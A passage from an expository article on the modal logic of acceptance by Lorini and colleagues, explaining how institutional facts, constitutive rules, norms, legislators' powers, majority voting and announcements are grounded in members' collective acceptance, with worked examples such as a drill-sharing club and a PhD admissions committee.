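# The logic of acceptance: how Emiliano Lorini and colleagues ground institutions in their members' attitudes

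## What it means to accept something as a member, and how the logic records it

The logic of acceptance is a formal language for describing institutions such as games, clubs, committees, parliaments and legal systems. Emiliano Lorini, Dominique Longin, Benoit Gaudou, Andreas Herzig and several co-authors developed it, mainly in papers from 2008 and 2009, to address an older philosophical question about what makes a rule or an institutional fact exist. An institutional fact, such as being married or being of legal drinking age, holds only within an institution. A young person becomes old enough to drink legally on a particular birthday, without any physical change that day. Lorini and his colleagues adopt the view that the new status exists because people accept it as members of the institution. In a legal system, the legislators' acceptance is what counts.

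The idea of accepting something as a member comes from the study of collective intentionality, the capacity of people to think and act as a "we". John Searle argues that this capacity is biologically innate and irreducible to individual attitudes, though he does not suppose that groups have their own minds. Raimo Tuomela, in *Collective acceptance, social institutions, and social reality*, treats institutions as norm-governed practices that give a new status to the practice or to something in it. On his account, institutions are supported by collective acceptance, in which people hold an attitude as group members, intend it for the group, and are collectively committed to what they have accepted.

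Margaret Gilbert gives the example of a poetry group that argues about a poem and arrives at a reading that stands as the group's view. In her account, as Gaudou, Herzig and colleagues recount in *On Modal Logics of Group Belief*, a group believes something if and only if its members jointly accept it. They jointly accept it if and only if it is common knowledge among them that each has openly expressed a willingness to accept it jointly with the others. This definition of joint acceptance uses the term it defines, and Gilbert later preferred to speak of members who have a joint commitment to believe something as a body.

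Computer scientists have also built models of institutions for multi-agent systems, in which software agents, robots or people interact while each makes its own choices. In *Logics for Games, Emotions and Institutions*, Lorini (2017) complains that these models leave out where the norms come from. In some, the agents simply comply with norms that exist to coordinate them. In more sophisticated ones, each agent decides whether to comply. Either way, the norms are already in place when the model starts, and no agent creates, maintains or changes them. Gaudou, Longin and colleagues (2008) introduced the logic of acceptance in *Anchoring Institutions in Agents' Attitudes* to fill this gap, with a view to systems that make their own institutions. In *The logic of acceptance* (2009), Lorini, Longin and colleagues then made the existence and change of norms, rules and institutional facts depend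 on what members accept.

### Acceptance, belief and common belief

To accept a proposition, in this sense, is to treat it as true in one's words and actions as a member of an institution, whatever one privately believes. The lecture course *Logics of individual and collective intentionality* (Herzig and Lorini 2009) gives the example of a lawyer who accepts in court that a client is innocent while privately believing the opposite. The lawyer can consistently do both because acceptance is voluntary, can rest on practical reasons, and varies with the setting, whereas belief aims at truth and depends on evidence, which is the same inside and outside the courtroom.

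Herzig and Lorini also state the difference formally. In the standard logic of belief, everyone believes "if I believe this, then it is true". Suppose the lawyer also had to believe "if I accept this in court, then it is true". The lawyer is aware of accepting the client's innocence in court, and so would have to believe that the client is innocent. The logic therefore must not include the second conditional as a general law.

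Like the lawyer, a whole group can accept something its members don't believe. In Tuomela's example, the Communist Party of Ruritania, an invented country, accepts at the end of the 1980s that capitalist countries will soon perish, though none of its members believes it. Members can also all believe something that isn't the group's view. Gilbert, borrowing a case from Durkheim and Mauss, imagines that every member of the Zuni tribe secretly believes the north to be the region of force and destruction. It would be odd to call this the tribe's view. Private belief is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a group's view.

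Common belief is the usual tool for making a group's beliefs public, as the second case seems to require, but it does not capture acceptance. A group has a common belief when everyone in it believes something, believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. Each person must therefore believe the thing, which rules out Ruritania. It also rules out a case of Lorini's, in which a parliament has voted for a military action and accepts that the action is legitimate, although members who voted against it believe the contrary. Nor does common belief require a group in any interesting sense, since two people who have never met can have a common belief that 2 + 2 = 4.

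The members of the Ruritanian party do share a belief about the acceptance, since everyone knows the party line and knows that the others know it. *Logics of Common Ground* builds a rival definition on this kind of belief. Following the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, it defines collective acceptance as the common belief that everyone accepts the proposition. This fits Ruritania well enough, since the members need only accept the doctrine, but it leaves out membership. Two people who grant a premise for the sake of argument, and know that they both do, satisfy the definition without belonging to any institution. Lorini and his co-authors also require the agents to identify with the same institution and recognise one another as its members, a condition they call "functioning as members".

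Gilbert, whose work lies behind much of this, rejects the label "acceptance". In *Belief and acceptance as features of groups* (2002), she defends the view that collective belief really is belief, against philosophers she calls rejectionists. One of them, K. Brad Wray, had argued in *Collective belief and acceptance* (2001) that groups adopt these views as a means to their goals, which is not how beliefs are formed. For most purposes, the logic doesn't depend on who is right, because it needs only the point both sides agree on, that a group's attitude is more than a sum of private beliefs.

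### Possible worlds and the acceptance operator

The formalism is a modal logic, so it works with possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might be, in which every proposition in the language is either true or false. To describe what a detective believes, a logician lists the worlds the detective has not ruled out. If the murderer is tall in all of them, the detective believes the murderer is tall. If the murderer is young in some and old in others, the detective has no belief about the murderer's age.

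Acceptance works the same way, except that the list of worlds belongs to a set of agents in an institutional context. Let C be a non-empty set of agents and x a context, such as a group, an organisation, a game or a legal system. For each world w, the set R_{C:x}(w) contains the worlds compatible with everything the agents in C accept together at w as members of x. Logicians call R_{C:x} an accessibility relation and say that the worlds in R_{C:x}(w) are accessible from w. The formula A_{C:x} φ is true at w exactly when φ is true at every world in R_{C:x}(w).

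If R_{C:x}(w) is empty, every φ is true at all the worlds in it, because there are none where φ could be false. The agents therefore "accept" everything, including a contradiction (written ⊥). Conversely, a contradiction is true at no world, so A_{C:x} ⊥ can be true only if the set is empty. Most logics of belief rule out this case, since a rational agent should not believe a contradiction. Lorini and his co-authors instead use A_{C:x} ⊥ to mean that the agents in C are not functioning together as members of x.

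This makes A_{C:x} φ, taken alone, a conditional: if the agents in C function together as members of x, they accept φ. To record that they really do accept φ as members, one writes ¬A_{C:x} ⊥ ∧ A_{C:x} φ, where ¬ is "not" and ∧ is "and". Hakli and Negri (2011), in *Reasoning about collectively accepted group beliefs*, illustrate the notation with a story of Gilbert's about two college committees that have exactly the same three members. As the Food Committee, the three accept that college members have to eat too much starch. As the Library Committee, they accept nothing of the kind. The record has three parts:

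- ¬A_{123:Food} ⊥ (the three function as the Food Committee);
- A_{123:Food} starch (as that committee, they accept the complaint);
- ¬A_{123:Library} starch (as the Library Committee, they do not).

The logic does not require a separate line to record that the three are functioning as the Library Committee. If they were not, they would accept every statement in that context, including the complaint about starch, which they do not accept there.

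The model specifies the group's relation R_{C:x} separately, so the individuals' relations don't determine what the group accepts. They would in the logic of common belief, where a group believes whatever is true at every world reachable by a chain of steps, each following some individual's relation. Suppose a model has a single world, which is accessible to agents 1 and 2 individually, as members of x. If the pair also has access to that world, the two function together as members. If the pair has access to no world, they do not. Both versions of the model satisfy all the axioms below, and the individuals accept exactly the same things in each. The versions differ in whether the two agents recognise each other, which can't be determined from what each accepts individually.

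Larger groups raise the same issue. In Herzig and Lorini's example, agents 1 and 2 recognise each other as owners of a property, and agents 3 and 4 recognise each other as owners of the same property, but the four do not recognise one another as its owners. Anyone using the logic therefore has to specify the attitudes of groups as well as individuals. Even three agents and one institution require seven relations, one for each non-empty set of agents.

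### The five axioms

The relations constrain one another to some extent. The 2009 paper has five axioms specific to acceptance, which Hakli and Negri restate with the matching conditions on models. In the table, B is any non-empty subset of C, y is any context (including x), i is any single agent, and the arrow means "if … then".

| Axiom | Formula | Condition on models |
|---|---|---|
| PAccess | A_{C:x} φ → A_{B:y} A_{C:x} φ | If v is in R_{B:y}(w), then R_{C:x}(v) ⊆ R_{C:x}(w) |
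| NAccess | ¬A_{C:x} φ → A_{B:y} ¬A_{C:x} φ | If v is in R_{B:y}(w), then R_{C:x}(w) ⊆ R_{C:x}(v) |
| Inc | (¬A_{C:x} ⊥ ∧ A_{C:x} φ) → A_{B:x} φ | If R_{C:x}(w) is not empty, then R_{B:x}(w) ⊆ R_{C:x}(w) |
| Unanim | A_{C:x} ((every i in C: A_{i:x} φ) → φ) | If v is in R_{C:x}(w), then v is in R_{i:x}(v) for some i in C |
| Mon | ¬A_{C:x} ⊥ → ¬A_{B:x} ⊥ | If R_{C:x}(w) is not empty, then R_{B:x}(w) is not empty |

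The logic also includes the basic principles common to all standard modal logics, under which agents accept every logical truth and every logical consequence of what they accept. This is a heavy idealisation, since it means that members of a tax tribunal who accept the tax code also accept everything that follows from it, including consequences no one has worked out yet.

PAccess and NAccess make a group's acceptances public within the group. By PAccess, if a group C accepts φ in institution x, then every subgroup B accepts, in any institution y, that C accepts φ in x. By NAccess, if C does not accept φ in x, then B accepts that C does not. To derive PAccess from its condition on the models, suppose φ is true throughout R_{C:x}(w), and let v be any world in R_{B:y}(w). Every world accessible to C from v is also accessible to C from w, so φ is true there and C accepts φ at v. Since v was arbitrary,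 B accepts that C accepts φ. NAccess requires the converse condition, that every world accessible to C from w is also accessible to C from v, so if φ fails at one of these worlds, C does not accept φ at v either.

Herzig and Lorini apply PAccess to three agents who are both French citizens and Catholics. As French citizens, they accept that the President of the Republic is the supreme authority (A_{123:France} President). As Catholics, they accept that the Pope is (A_{123:Catholic} Pope). By PAccess, agents 1 and 2 accept, as Catholics, that all three accept the President's authority as French citizens. They also accept, as French citizens, that all three accept the Pope's authority as Catholics.

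A model with three worlds shows that the agents have not contradicted themselves, even though there can be only one supreme authority. Let w be the actual world, u a world where only the President is supreme, and v a world where only the Pope is. For every agent and set of agents, let the only world accessible from any world be u in the French context and v in the Catholic context. All five conditions hold. The agents accept as Catholics that the Pope is supreme, because he is supreme at v. At v it is also true that they accept the President as supreme as French citizens, because u is the only world accessible from v in the French context. So, as Catholics, they acknowledge that they accept the President's supremacy as French citizens, but they do not accept it as Catholics.

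Together, the two axioms imply that agents who function as members of any institution cannot be mistaken about what a group containing them accepts, in that institution or in another. The model therefore cannot represent a committee member who misreads the minutes and is wrong about what the committee accepts. By contrast, a person may wrongly believe that a common belief exists. Herzig and Lorini keep the restriction on acceptance when they add private beliefs to the logic. Each member believes that the group accepts φ whenever it does, and believes that it does not whenever it does not. In the Ruritanian party, every member therefore believes that the party accepts the doctrine and that every other member believes so too, even though there may be no member who believes the doctrine itself.

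By Inc, short for inclusion, whatever a group accepts, its subgroups and individual members also accept. If two players of the detective game Clue accept, as players, that Mrs Red is the killer, then each of them accepts it as a player. Inc needs the premise ¬A_{C:x} ⊥ because a group that is not functioning vacuously accepts everything, and without the premise each of its members would have to accept everything too.

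Inc would be much less plausible if acceptance carried no label for the context. Gaudou, Herzig and colleagues describe two coworkers who agree in conversation that a third person is a moron. Their boss joins them and calls the same person smart, and all three quickly agree that he is. Because the pair and the trio hold opposite views, the researchers leave Inc out of a related logic of group belief that has no contexts. In the logic of acceptance, the two conversations can be labelled x and y, so the views no longer conflict. Under a single label, Inc would imply that the pair accept both that the person is smart and that he is not, which would mean that they are not functioning as members at all.

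Unanim leads upwards, from single members to the group. The members of x accept that, if each of them accepts φ as a member, then φ is true. The condition on models secures this by placing every world v that the group accepts among the worlds that at least one member accepts at v; if all the members at v accept φ, then φ is true at v. So once a group accepts of each member that he or she accepts φ, the group accepts φ. Short of unanimity, nothing follows. In one of Herzig and Lorini's models of a parliament, agents 1 and 2 accept a war, singly and as a pair, and agent 3 accepts that there should be none. The three together accept neither position. (Hakli and Negri argue that Unanim and Inc pull apart once the logic has to represent voting.)

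### Eleven players and ten

Mon, for monotonicity, is the axiom that Lorini and colleagues have wavered over. Under it, if a set of agents functions together as members of an institution, so does every smaller set drawn from it. Hakli and Negri point out a consequence: if two agents are not functioning together as members of an institution, no larger group that includes them is either.

Herzig and Lorini's counterexample to Mon is that eleven players make up a football team, but ten of them do not. If functioning as members of the team means making up the team, Mon is false. Their lectures omit Mon, and Hakli and Negri note that two 2009 papers do too: *Tableaux for Acceptance Logic*, by de Boer, Herzig and colleagues, which gives a method for testing formulas of the logic automatically, and *On the dynamics of institutional agreements*, by Herzig, de Lima and Lorini.

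Gaudou, Herzig and colleagues nevertheless defend the axiom in their later chapter on group belief. They use the football team against the corresponding principle for groups in a strong sense, but keep Mon for acceptance. They take ¬A_{C:x} ⊥ to mean that every agent in C identifies as a member of x and recognises every other agent in C as a member. Ten players out of eleven can meet this condition, because it doesn't require C to be a complete group. Hakli and Negri similarly say that, with Mon, one must read C as possibly part of a larger group within x.

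So the disagreement is largely about what the formula means, and neither reading fits easily with the rest of the logic. On the strong reading, the problem is Unanim. If φ is a contradiction, the axiom has the eleven players accept that at least one of them, alone, is functioning as a member of the team. But if ten players are not a team, one player isn't either. On the weak reading, the problem arises when members learn something new. Suppose that agent 1 accepts that p is false, agent 2 accepts that p is true, and the pair together accepts neither. *On the dynamics of institutional agreements* models learning p by making every world where p is false inaccessible. This leaves agent 1 with no accessible worlds, while the pair keeps some. The two would then be functioning together as members although agent 1 alone would not, which Mon forbids.

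The choice also affects what follows from Inc. If the two Clue players accept that Mrs Red is guilty, Inc yields A_{1:Clue} guilty, which means only that player 1 accepts her guilt if player 1 functions as a player. Mon guarantees that this condition is met, but without Mon one has to assume it separately for each player. This adds little work in a two-player game, and it is a sensible precaution for an institution that can function only with enough members, such as a football team or a committee that needs a quorum.

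## Deriving institutional facts, norms and legislators' powers from acceptance

### What is true in an informal institution

Suppose three neighbours, Ana, Ben and Carla, run a small club to share a drill, with nobody in charge. The club is an informal institution. According to Lorini's 2017 survey, a fact is true in an informal institution if and only if the members collectively accept it there. His example is a language, in which an utterance has its meaning because the speakers accept that it does.

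To turn this into a formula, one has to say which sets of members must do the accepting. In the 2008 version of the logic it is all of them, according to Adam, Louis and Demolombe (2008), in *Formalising the institutional interpretation of actions in an extended BDI logics*. If [x]φ stands for "φ is true in institution x", the definition is:

- [x]φ = A_{C:x} φ for every non-empty set of agents C.

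"Every set" includes sets that contain the postman. The postman and Ana, for example, do not function together as members of the club, so they vacuously accept everything, including φ. Only a set of agents who do function together as members can prevent φ from being true in the club.

Both large and small sets of members matter. Each of the three neighbours might treat Sunday as the deadline for returning the drill without having seen the others do so. Each then accepts the deadline as a member, but the three together may not accept it, in which case the club has no deadline. Conversely, if Carla functions as a member and does not accept the deadline, it is not true in the club, however firmly Ana and Ben accept it, because acceptance by most members is not enough under the definition.

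If no set of agents functions as members of an institution x, [x]φ is true for every φ. This has the odd result that in a disbanded club the drill is both reserved and not reserved. A modeller therefore needs to add ¬[x]⊥ to record that the club still exists.

### Constitutive rules

In the club, writing one's name on a sheet in Ana's shed counts as reserving the drill. This is a constitutive rule, of the form "X counts as Y in institution x". As Adam and colleagues report, the 2008 version treats such a rule as a conditional that is true in the institution but not in every context:

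- φ ▷_x ψ = [x](φ → ψ) and, for at least one context y, ¬[y](φ → ψ).

The booking rule qualifies because the members accept that a name on the sheet reserves the drill, while a name on a sheet reserves nothing in Ben's household. Adam and colleagues have a neater example, though they use it for a different purpose. A nod means "yes" in French gestural language and "no" in Bulgarian, so "if someone nods, they are saying yes" is true in the first institution but not in the second.

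Without the clause about other contexts, every logical truth would be a constitutive rule. The members accept that if Ben has signed, then Ben has signed, but this creates no new fact. The clause also excludes conditionals that people accept in every context, such as "if someone drops a drill in a pond, it gets wet".

The drawback is that the club's rules now depend on what else is in the model. If the club is the only context, then y must also be the club, and no conditional can be both true and not true there, so a model of a single institution has no constitutive rules. The 2008 version avoids this by always including a "private context", in which what a single agent accepts is what that agent believes. Even so, a rule shared by every context would not be constitutive in any of them.

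A second difficulty comes from the arrow, because in standard logic φ → ψ is true whenever φ is false. The members accept that the shed has not burned down, so they also accept that if it has burned down, Carla owns the drill. As long as there is another context in which people do not accept this conditional, the definition makes it a constitutive rule of the club that the shed's burning down counts as Carla's owning the drill, although no club has such a rule.

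The logicians Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot had earlier treated "counts as" as a conditional of its own kind. In Sileno's (2015) summary of their account, in *Revisiting constitutive rules*, one state of affairs or action counts as another when it is sufficient to guarantee that the institution creates the other. Adam and colleagues build on this approach, and write φ ⇒_s ψ for "φ counts as ψ in institution s" and D_s φ for "it is officially established in s that φ".

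The two conditionals share some laws, such as the law that if φ counts as ψ and also as χ, then it counts as both together. Adam and colleagues also have an axiom by which, if φ counts as ψ and ψ counts as χ, then φ counts as χ. This can fail in the logic of acceptance. If the club accepts that the drill is reserved exactly when someone has signed, then signing counts as reserving and reserving counts as signing. But signing does not count as signing, because "if someone has signed, someone has signed" is true in every context.

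The treatment of facts that nobody has noticed matters more in practice. Suppose Ben has signed, but the sheet has slipped behind the workbench and no one has seen it. Adam and colleagues have another axiom by which, if φ counts as something in s and φ is true, then s officially establishes φ. It follows that the drill is officially reserved, but in the logic of acceptance it isn't. Let just two worlds be compatible with what the members accept, one where Ben has signed and the drill is reserved, and one where neither is the case. The rule holds in both worlds, so the members accept it, but they don't accept that the drill is reserved, because they would also have to accept that Ben has signed.

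This seems a fair description of a club of three, but it fits less well where the law attaches a status to a plain physical fact. If the registry has a person's date of birth wrong, that person is still usually understood to come of age on the right day, and Adam and colleagues' approach yields that result directly. However, their operator D_s represents what is in the institution's registry and does not explain whose attitudes sustain the registry.

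### Obligations and two kinds of permission

So far the club can reserve a drill but cannot require anyone to return it. *The logic of acceptance* grounds obligations and permissions in the members' acceptances, as it does constitutive rules. Adam and colleagues report that the 2008 version uses standard deontic operators. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. In its standard form, Oφ ("it is obligatory that φ") is true when φ is true in every ideal world, and φ is permitted when it is not forbidden (¬O¬φ).

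Lorini's survey lists obligation, weak permission and strong permission among the notions that the 2009 paper analyses. Something is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it, and strongly permitted if a norm allows it. One can write all three with the operators [x] and O, as follows.

| Norm | Formula | Example in the club |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | [x]Oφ | The members accept that borrowers must return the drill clean |
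| Weak permission | ¬[x]O¬φ | The members have no rule against lending the drill to a friend |
| Strong permission | [x]¬O¬φ | The members accept that borrowers may keep the drill overnight |

The two permissions differ only in where the outer negation stands. Weak permission, ¬[x]O¬φ, means that the institution has no prohibition on φ, perhaps because nobody has ever thought about the matter. Strong permission, [x]¬O¬φ, means that the members accept that φ is not forbidden. As long as somebody functions as a member, whatever is strongly permitted is also weakly permitted, since otherwise the members would accept both that it is forbidden and that it is not. The converse fails. Lending the drill to a friend may be weakly permitted only because the club has not discussed it, and the club may later forbid it. A prohibition also needs the acceptance of every functioning set, so if Carla alone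 does not accept that lending to friends is forbidden, it is weakly permitted.

Anyone who uses the standard operator O also takes over its known defects. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, review a puzzle of Roderick Chisholm's about duties that arise when someone has broken another duty. A version for the club has four statements:

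- Borrowers must return the drill clean (O clean).
- It must be that, if they return it clean, they pay no cleaning charge (O(clean → ¬pay)).
- If they do not return it clean, they must pay the charge (¬clean → O pay).
- Ben has not returned it clean (¬clean).

The statements about clean drills imply that Ben must not pay. The other two imply that he must pay, and standard deontic logic does not allow both. Members who accept all four statements therefore accept a contradiction and do not function as members of the club. Other translations into the standard language avoid the contradiction, but they make one of the statements follow from another, though the statements seem independent in English. The usual remedy is an operator for conditional obligation ("given that the drill is dirty, the borrower must pay"), and a modeller whose institution has penalties will need something similar.

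### Rules that people follow without accepting them

All these definitions assume that a norm exists because people accept it. Lawless (2025), in *Against acceptance theories of social norms*, rejects this assumption. He opposes theories on which a rule is a social norm in a community only if the members generally accept it. Their proponents grant that a rule few people accept can still structure how people deal with one another, but they do not call it a social norm. Lawless argues that this boundary is arbitrary, because we invoke social norms to explain what people do or what they should do, and accepted rules do not form a category that deserves separate attention for either purpose. He prefers a "practice theory", on which a rule is a social norm as long as people cooperate with practices that represent it as valid, whether or not they accept the rule.

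The objection is weaker against Lorini and his colleagues than it looks, because they use "accept" in an unusual sense. Suppose all three neighbours privately think the cleaning rule is silly, but each cleans the drill, reminds the others to do so and apologises for lapses. If accepting a rule meant endorsing it, the club would have no such norm, and Lawless would have a good case. In the logic of acceptance, the neighbours accept the rule because they treat it as valid in what they say and do as members. A practice theorist would say something similar.

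The two views differ over membership. Tenants might follow their landlord's rules about a shared drill, and remind one another of them, without thinking of themselves as members of anything. Lawless can count these rules as social norms. In the logic, no set of tenants functions as members, so every rule is trivially true in the "institution", along with its opposite. The views also differ when a single member holds out. If Carla, as a member, does not treat cleaning as obligatory but puts up with the reminders, a practice theorist can still say that the norm exists, but under the informal definition it does not.

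The difference between the club and the tenants may hardly matter for predicting whether the drill comes back clean, which is Lawless's point. It matters more for understanding how the rule could change. In the club, the neighbours can end the rule by collectively ceasing to accept it. The tenants have no such power among themselves, and would have to deal with the landlord or stop cooperating.

Spiekermann and Dietrich (2025), in *What Are Social Norms?*, raise the related objection that attitudes alone do not make a norm. In their view, people make norms by communicating, often without words, much as legislators make a law by voting or parties make a contract by signing it. This brings social norms closer to legal ones, whereas Lorini and Longin explain both kinds by an attitude.

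### When legislators decide

Suppose the club grows to forty households and appoints Ana and Ben as a committee to make its rules. Under the informal definition, a rule that one newcomer has never heard of would not be a rule of the club. Adam and colleagues criticize the 2008 version on these grounds. It equates institutional facts with what all the agents accept, which implies that every agent is always aware of every institutional fact. They consider this tolerable in an informal institution but not in a legal one.

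*Anchoring Institutions in Agents' Attitudes* had left legal institutions for later work, which followed in the same year. Lorini and Longin (2008), in *A Logical Account of Institutions*, introduce the legislator, a role whose function is to create and change legal facts such as obligations and permissions. A norm is valid if the legislators accept that it is. Lorini's survey generalises this to all the facts of a formal institution. With Leg(x) for the set of legislators of x, the definition becomes:

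- φ is true in the formal institution x if and only if A_{Leg(x):x} φ.

The legal drinking age in France, for example, is 18 because the French legal authority accepts that it is. A teenager who thinks it is 21 is mistaken about the law and does not change it. This removes the objection about awareness, at least for ordinary members. The axioms PAccess and Inc carry a group's acceptances only to its own subsets, so other people do not automatically accept what Ana and Ben accept as a committee. Ana and Ben still cannot be wrong about what they accept together.

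Hakli and Negri find two principles about legislators in the 2009 paper and give their formulas:

- ¬A_{Leg(x):x} ⊥ (the legislators function together as members of x);
- A_{C:x} ((every i in Leg(x): A_{i:x} φ) → φ) (the agents in C accept that, if each legislator accepts φ, then φ is true).

The logic has an axiom requiring that legislators function together. Without it, a committee that had stopped functioning would make every rule valid together with its opposite. But because the axiom holds at every world in every model, the logic cannot describe a club that is between committees, or a country that has dissolved its parliament and not yet elected another.

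The other principle lets the legislators' decisions reach the members. It has the form of Unanim, with the legislators in place of the whole group. Suppose the committee extends loans to three days, and a newcomer reads the notice in the shed. The newcomer now accepts that Ana and Ben each accept the new limit. By the principle, the newcomer also accepts that if they both accept it, it is the limit. Since agents accept the consequences of what they accept, the newcomer accepts the limit. A member who has not read the notice lacks the first step and may go on accepting the old limit, although the new one is already valid. (Members who know of a decision and reject it are harder to handle, as Hakli and Negri show.)

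### Hart's rule of recognition

These formulas do not explain why Ana and Ben are the legislators, because the modeller supplies the set Leg(x). The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered the corresponding question about legal systems. He held that a legal system rests on an ultimate "rule of recognition", which gives the criteria by which any other rule counts as valid. This rule exists because people accept it, not because it is valid by some further standard.

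Lorini's survey describes the legislators' acceptance as close to Hart's idea and gives Italy as an example. The Italian legal authority accepts that a norm is valid if parliament has promulgated it and the *Gazzetta Ufficiale*, the state's official gazette, has published it, which the logic expresses as a conditional that the legislators accept. If they also accept that parliament has promulgated a certain norm and that the *Gazzetta* has published it, it follows that they accept the norm as valid.

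This step makes the theory much more believable. Few legislators have read all of their country's law, and most of it predates their careers. They don't need an attitude to each statute, because they accept a general test and accept that the statutes have passed it. The idealisation that agents accept every consequence of what they accept is awkward elsewhere but useful here.

This account still differs from how lawyers usually think about legislation. On views like Hart's, as Reiland explains in *What Is It to Accept a Rule?*, a rule can be in force either because a legislative authority has enacted it or because people accept it. For Lorini and Longin, enactment matters only through acceptance. If every legislator stopped accepting a statute, and also stopped accepting the test that makes it valid, the statute would lapse without a repeal. Someone who thinks enactment is enough would say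 the statute remained in force until the legislators repealed it.

### Norms of competence, and the acts that use them

Legislators usually leave some decisions to others. The club's committee, for example, might let Carla, as treasurer, set the deposit for the drill. Lorini and Longin use the term "norm of competence" for a rule that assigns powers to the holders of a role, and argue that such norms provide the criteria for institutional change. Whether a new deposit is valid depends on whether a norm of competence gave anyone the power to introduce it.

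The club's norm can take the same shape as the legislator principle. For a deposit of 20 euros, one can write:

- A_{Leg(x):x} (A_{Carla:x} deposit20 → deposit20).

The committee accepts that if Carla, as a member of the club, accepts that the deposit is 20 euros, then it is 20 euros. This rule covers a single matter and the committee can withdraw it, whereas the legislator principle is an axiom. The rule works only once the committee accepts that Carla has set the amount. Carla isn't on the committee, so her acceptances are not automatically public to Ana and Ben, and a deposit she settles on in private has no effect.

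Adam and colleagues would describe her power differently. In their logic, an agent has an institutional power if, under certain conditions, the agent's performing a certain procedure counts as creating a new institutional fact. Carla's power would be that her writing "20 euros" on the noticeboard counts as setting the deposit. They complain that the 2008 version can't express this because it has no operators for what happens before and after an action. Norms of competence address only part of this complaint, because they identify whose acceptance can change a rule but not the act by which that person exercises the power.

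Other papers by Lorini and his colleagues fill some of these gaps. *On the dynamics of institutional agreements* adds operators for what members accept after they learn something. *Anchoring the Institutional Dimension of Speech Acts in Agents' Attitudes*, by Lorini, Longin and Gaudou, combines acceptance with goals and actions, and treats speech acts as institutional actions, though only in informal institutions.

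An example from Adam and colleagues shows why a model needs to represent actions. A salesman offers a client a very low price. The rules of trade permit the offer, which commits the company to sell at that price. The company's own rules forbid the offer because they do not allow sales at a loss, and the salesman may face a sanction. The logic of acceptance can already represent both institutional contexts and record a different verdict in each. To derive those verdicts from what the salesman did, it also needs a way to represent the offer as an action.

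## Modelling votes, announcements and changed agreements

### From members' views to the group's view

Under the axiom Unanim, a group holds a view only when all its members agree, and many institutions cannot wait for unanimity. Porello (2017), in *Logics for modelling collective attitudes*, gives the example of three smoke sensors in different parts of a room. An alarm that sounds only when all three detect smoke stays silent until the smoke reaches the last sensor. Parliaments and committees usually decide by majority, or leave the decision to a few people.

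Herzig and Lorini write both procedures as variants of Unanim. Let J be a part of the group C that outnumbers the rest of C, and let Leader(x) be the set of leaders of x:

- Majority: A_{C:x} ((every i in J: A_{i:x} φ) → φ)
- Leadership: A_{C:x} ((every i in Leader(x): A_{i:x} φ) → φ)

The leadership rule has the same form as the principle about legislators. Uncounted votes have no effect under either variant, because the agents in C must also accept that the voters accept φ.

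A group can also base what it accepts on what its members believe. In another of Herzig and Lorini's examples, the members of the World Health Organization accept that if each of them believes swine flu is a pandemic, then it is one. Once they have all expressed that opinion, and so accept that each of them believes it, they accept that swine flu is a pandemic. This rule suits a body of experts but not every institution. Two children may accept, as players in a game, that a broom is a horse, while also accepting that neither of them believes it. If the rule about beliefs applied to their game, they would also have to accept that the broom is not a horse.

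### Why majority rule cannot be an axiom

Unanim holds for every group, institution and proposition. Herzig and Lorini prove that Majority would have absurd results if it were equally general. When every set of agents functions as members, a view that two agents share would spread to everyone as soon as everyone accepted that the two share it.

Suppose members 1 and 2 of a forty-member assembly together accept φ, and the forty accept that they do. Suppose the forty also accept that every set of members functions together, which Mon guarantees if the whole assembly does. Members 1 and 2 are a majority in the trio they form with, say, member 17, so the trio accepts φ, and by Inc member 17 accepts φ too. The same argument works for each of the other thirty-seven members. The forty accept every premise of the argument, so they accept that each of them accepts φ, and by Unanim the assembly accepts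 φ.

Another pair who rejected φ could spread ¬φ in the same way, and the assembly would then accept a contradiction. This happens because the majority rule applies to every group of three members. A modeller can avoid it by assuming the rule only for one particular body, such as the full assembly.

### The discursive dilemma

Majority rule can cause a contradiction even in a single committee whose members are all consistent. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces the problem to work on court decisions by Kornhauser and Sager in 1986, with earlier versions from 1922 and 1952. List and Pettit's mathematical treatment in 2002 opened the field of judgment aggregation. Porello illustrates the problem with three of the nine votes in the US Supreme Court case *Arizona v. Fulminante*. The court had to revise the trial if the defendant's confession was coerced and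 had affected the outcome. Each condition had the support of two of the three justices, but only one justice accepted both, so the other two voted against revising the trial.

In Herzig and Lorini's version, three people decide on admissions to a PhD programme. Under the admission rule, a student qualifies if and only if he or she is good at mathematics and at writing English.

| | Mathematics | English | Admission rule | Admit |
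|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| In favour | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

With c for the committee, the premises are:

- ¬A_{123:c} ⊥ ∧ A_{123:c} (adm ↔ (math ∧ eng)) (the three function as the committee and accept the admission rule);
- A_{123:c} A_{1:c} (math ∧ eng);
- A_{123:c} A_{2:c} (math ∧ ¬eng);
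- A_{123:c} A_{3:c} (¬math ∧ eng);
- A_{123:c} ((every i in J: A_{i:c} φ) → φ), where J is any two or more of the members and φ is math, eng, adm or the negation of one of these.

The contradiction follows in six steps:

1. Members 1 and 2 accept math, so by majority the committee accepts math.
2. Members 1 and 3 accept eng, so the committee accepts eng.
3. By the admission rule, the committee accepts adm.
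4. By PAccess and NAccess, the committee accepts that it functions and that it accepts the admission rule. By Inc, it then accepts that each member accepts the rule.
5. Member 2 accepts ¬eng and member 3 accepts ¬math, so by the rule each of them accepts ¬adm.
6. By majority, the committee accepts ¬adm, and therefore ⊥, although by the first premise it does not.

### Announcements and acceptance shifts

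These premises describe the committee at a single moment, but its members speak in turn and listen to one another. Herzig, de Lima and Lorini, in *On the dynamics of institutional agreements*, add two kinds of event to the logic. An announcement, x!ψ, is the event in which the agents learn in context x that ψ is true. The formula [x!ψ]φ means that φ is true after every possible occurrence of that event. The announcement makes every world where ψ is false inaccessible in context x and does not change other contexts.

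In the example of Ben's lost booking, somebody finds the booking sheet behind the workbench and tells the others. This announcement removes the worlds where Ben has not signed. The drill is reserved in all the remaining worlds, so the members now accept that it is reserved.

One can work this out without drawing the worlds, by using reduction axioms. A reduction axiom equates a formula about what holds after an event with a formula about what holds before it. Since an announcement only removes worlds where ψ is false, the equivalence for acceptance in the same context is:

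- [x!ψ] A_{C:x} φ ↔ A_{C:x} (ψ → [x!ψ]φ).

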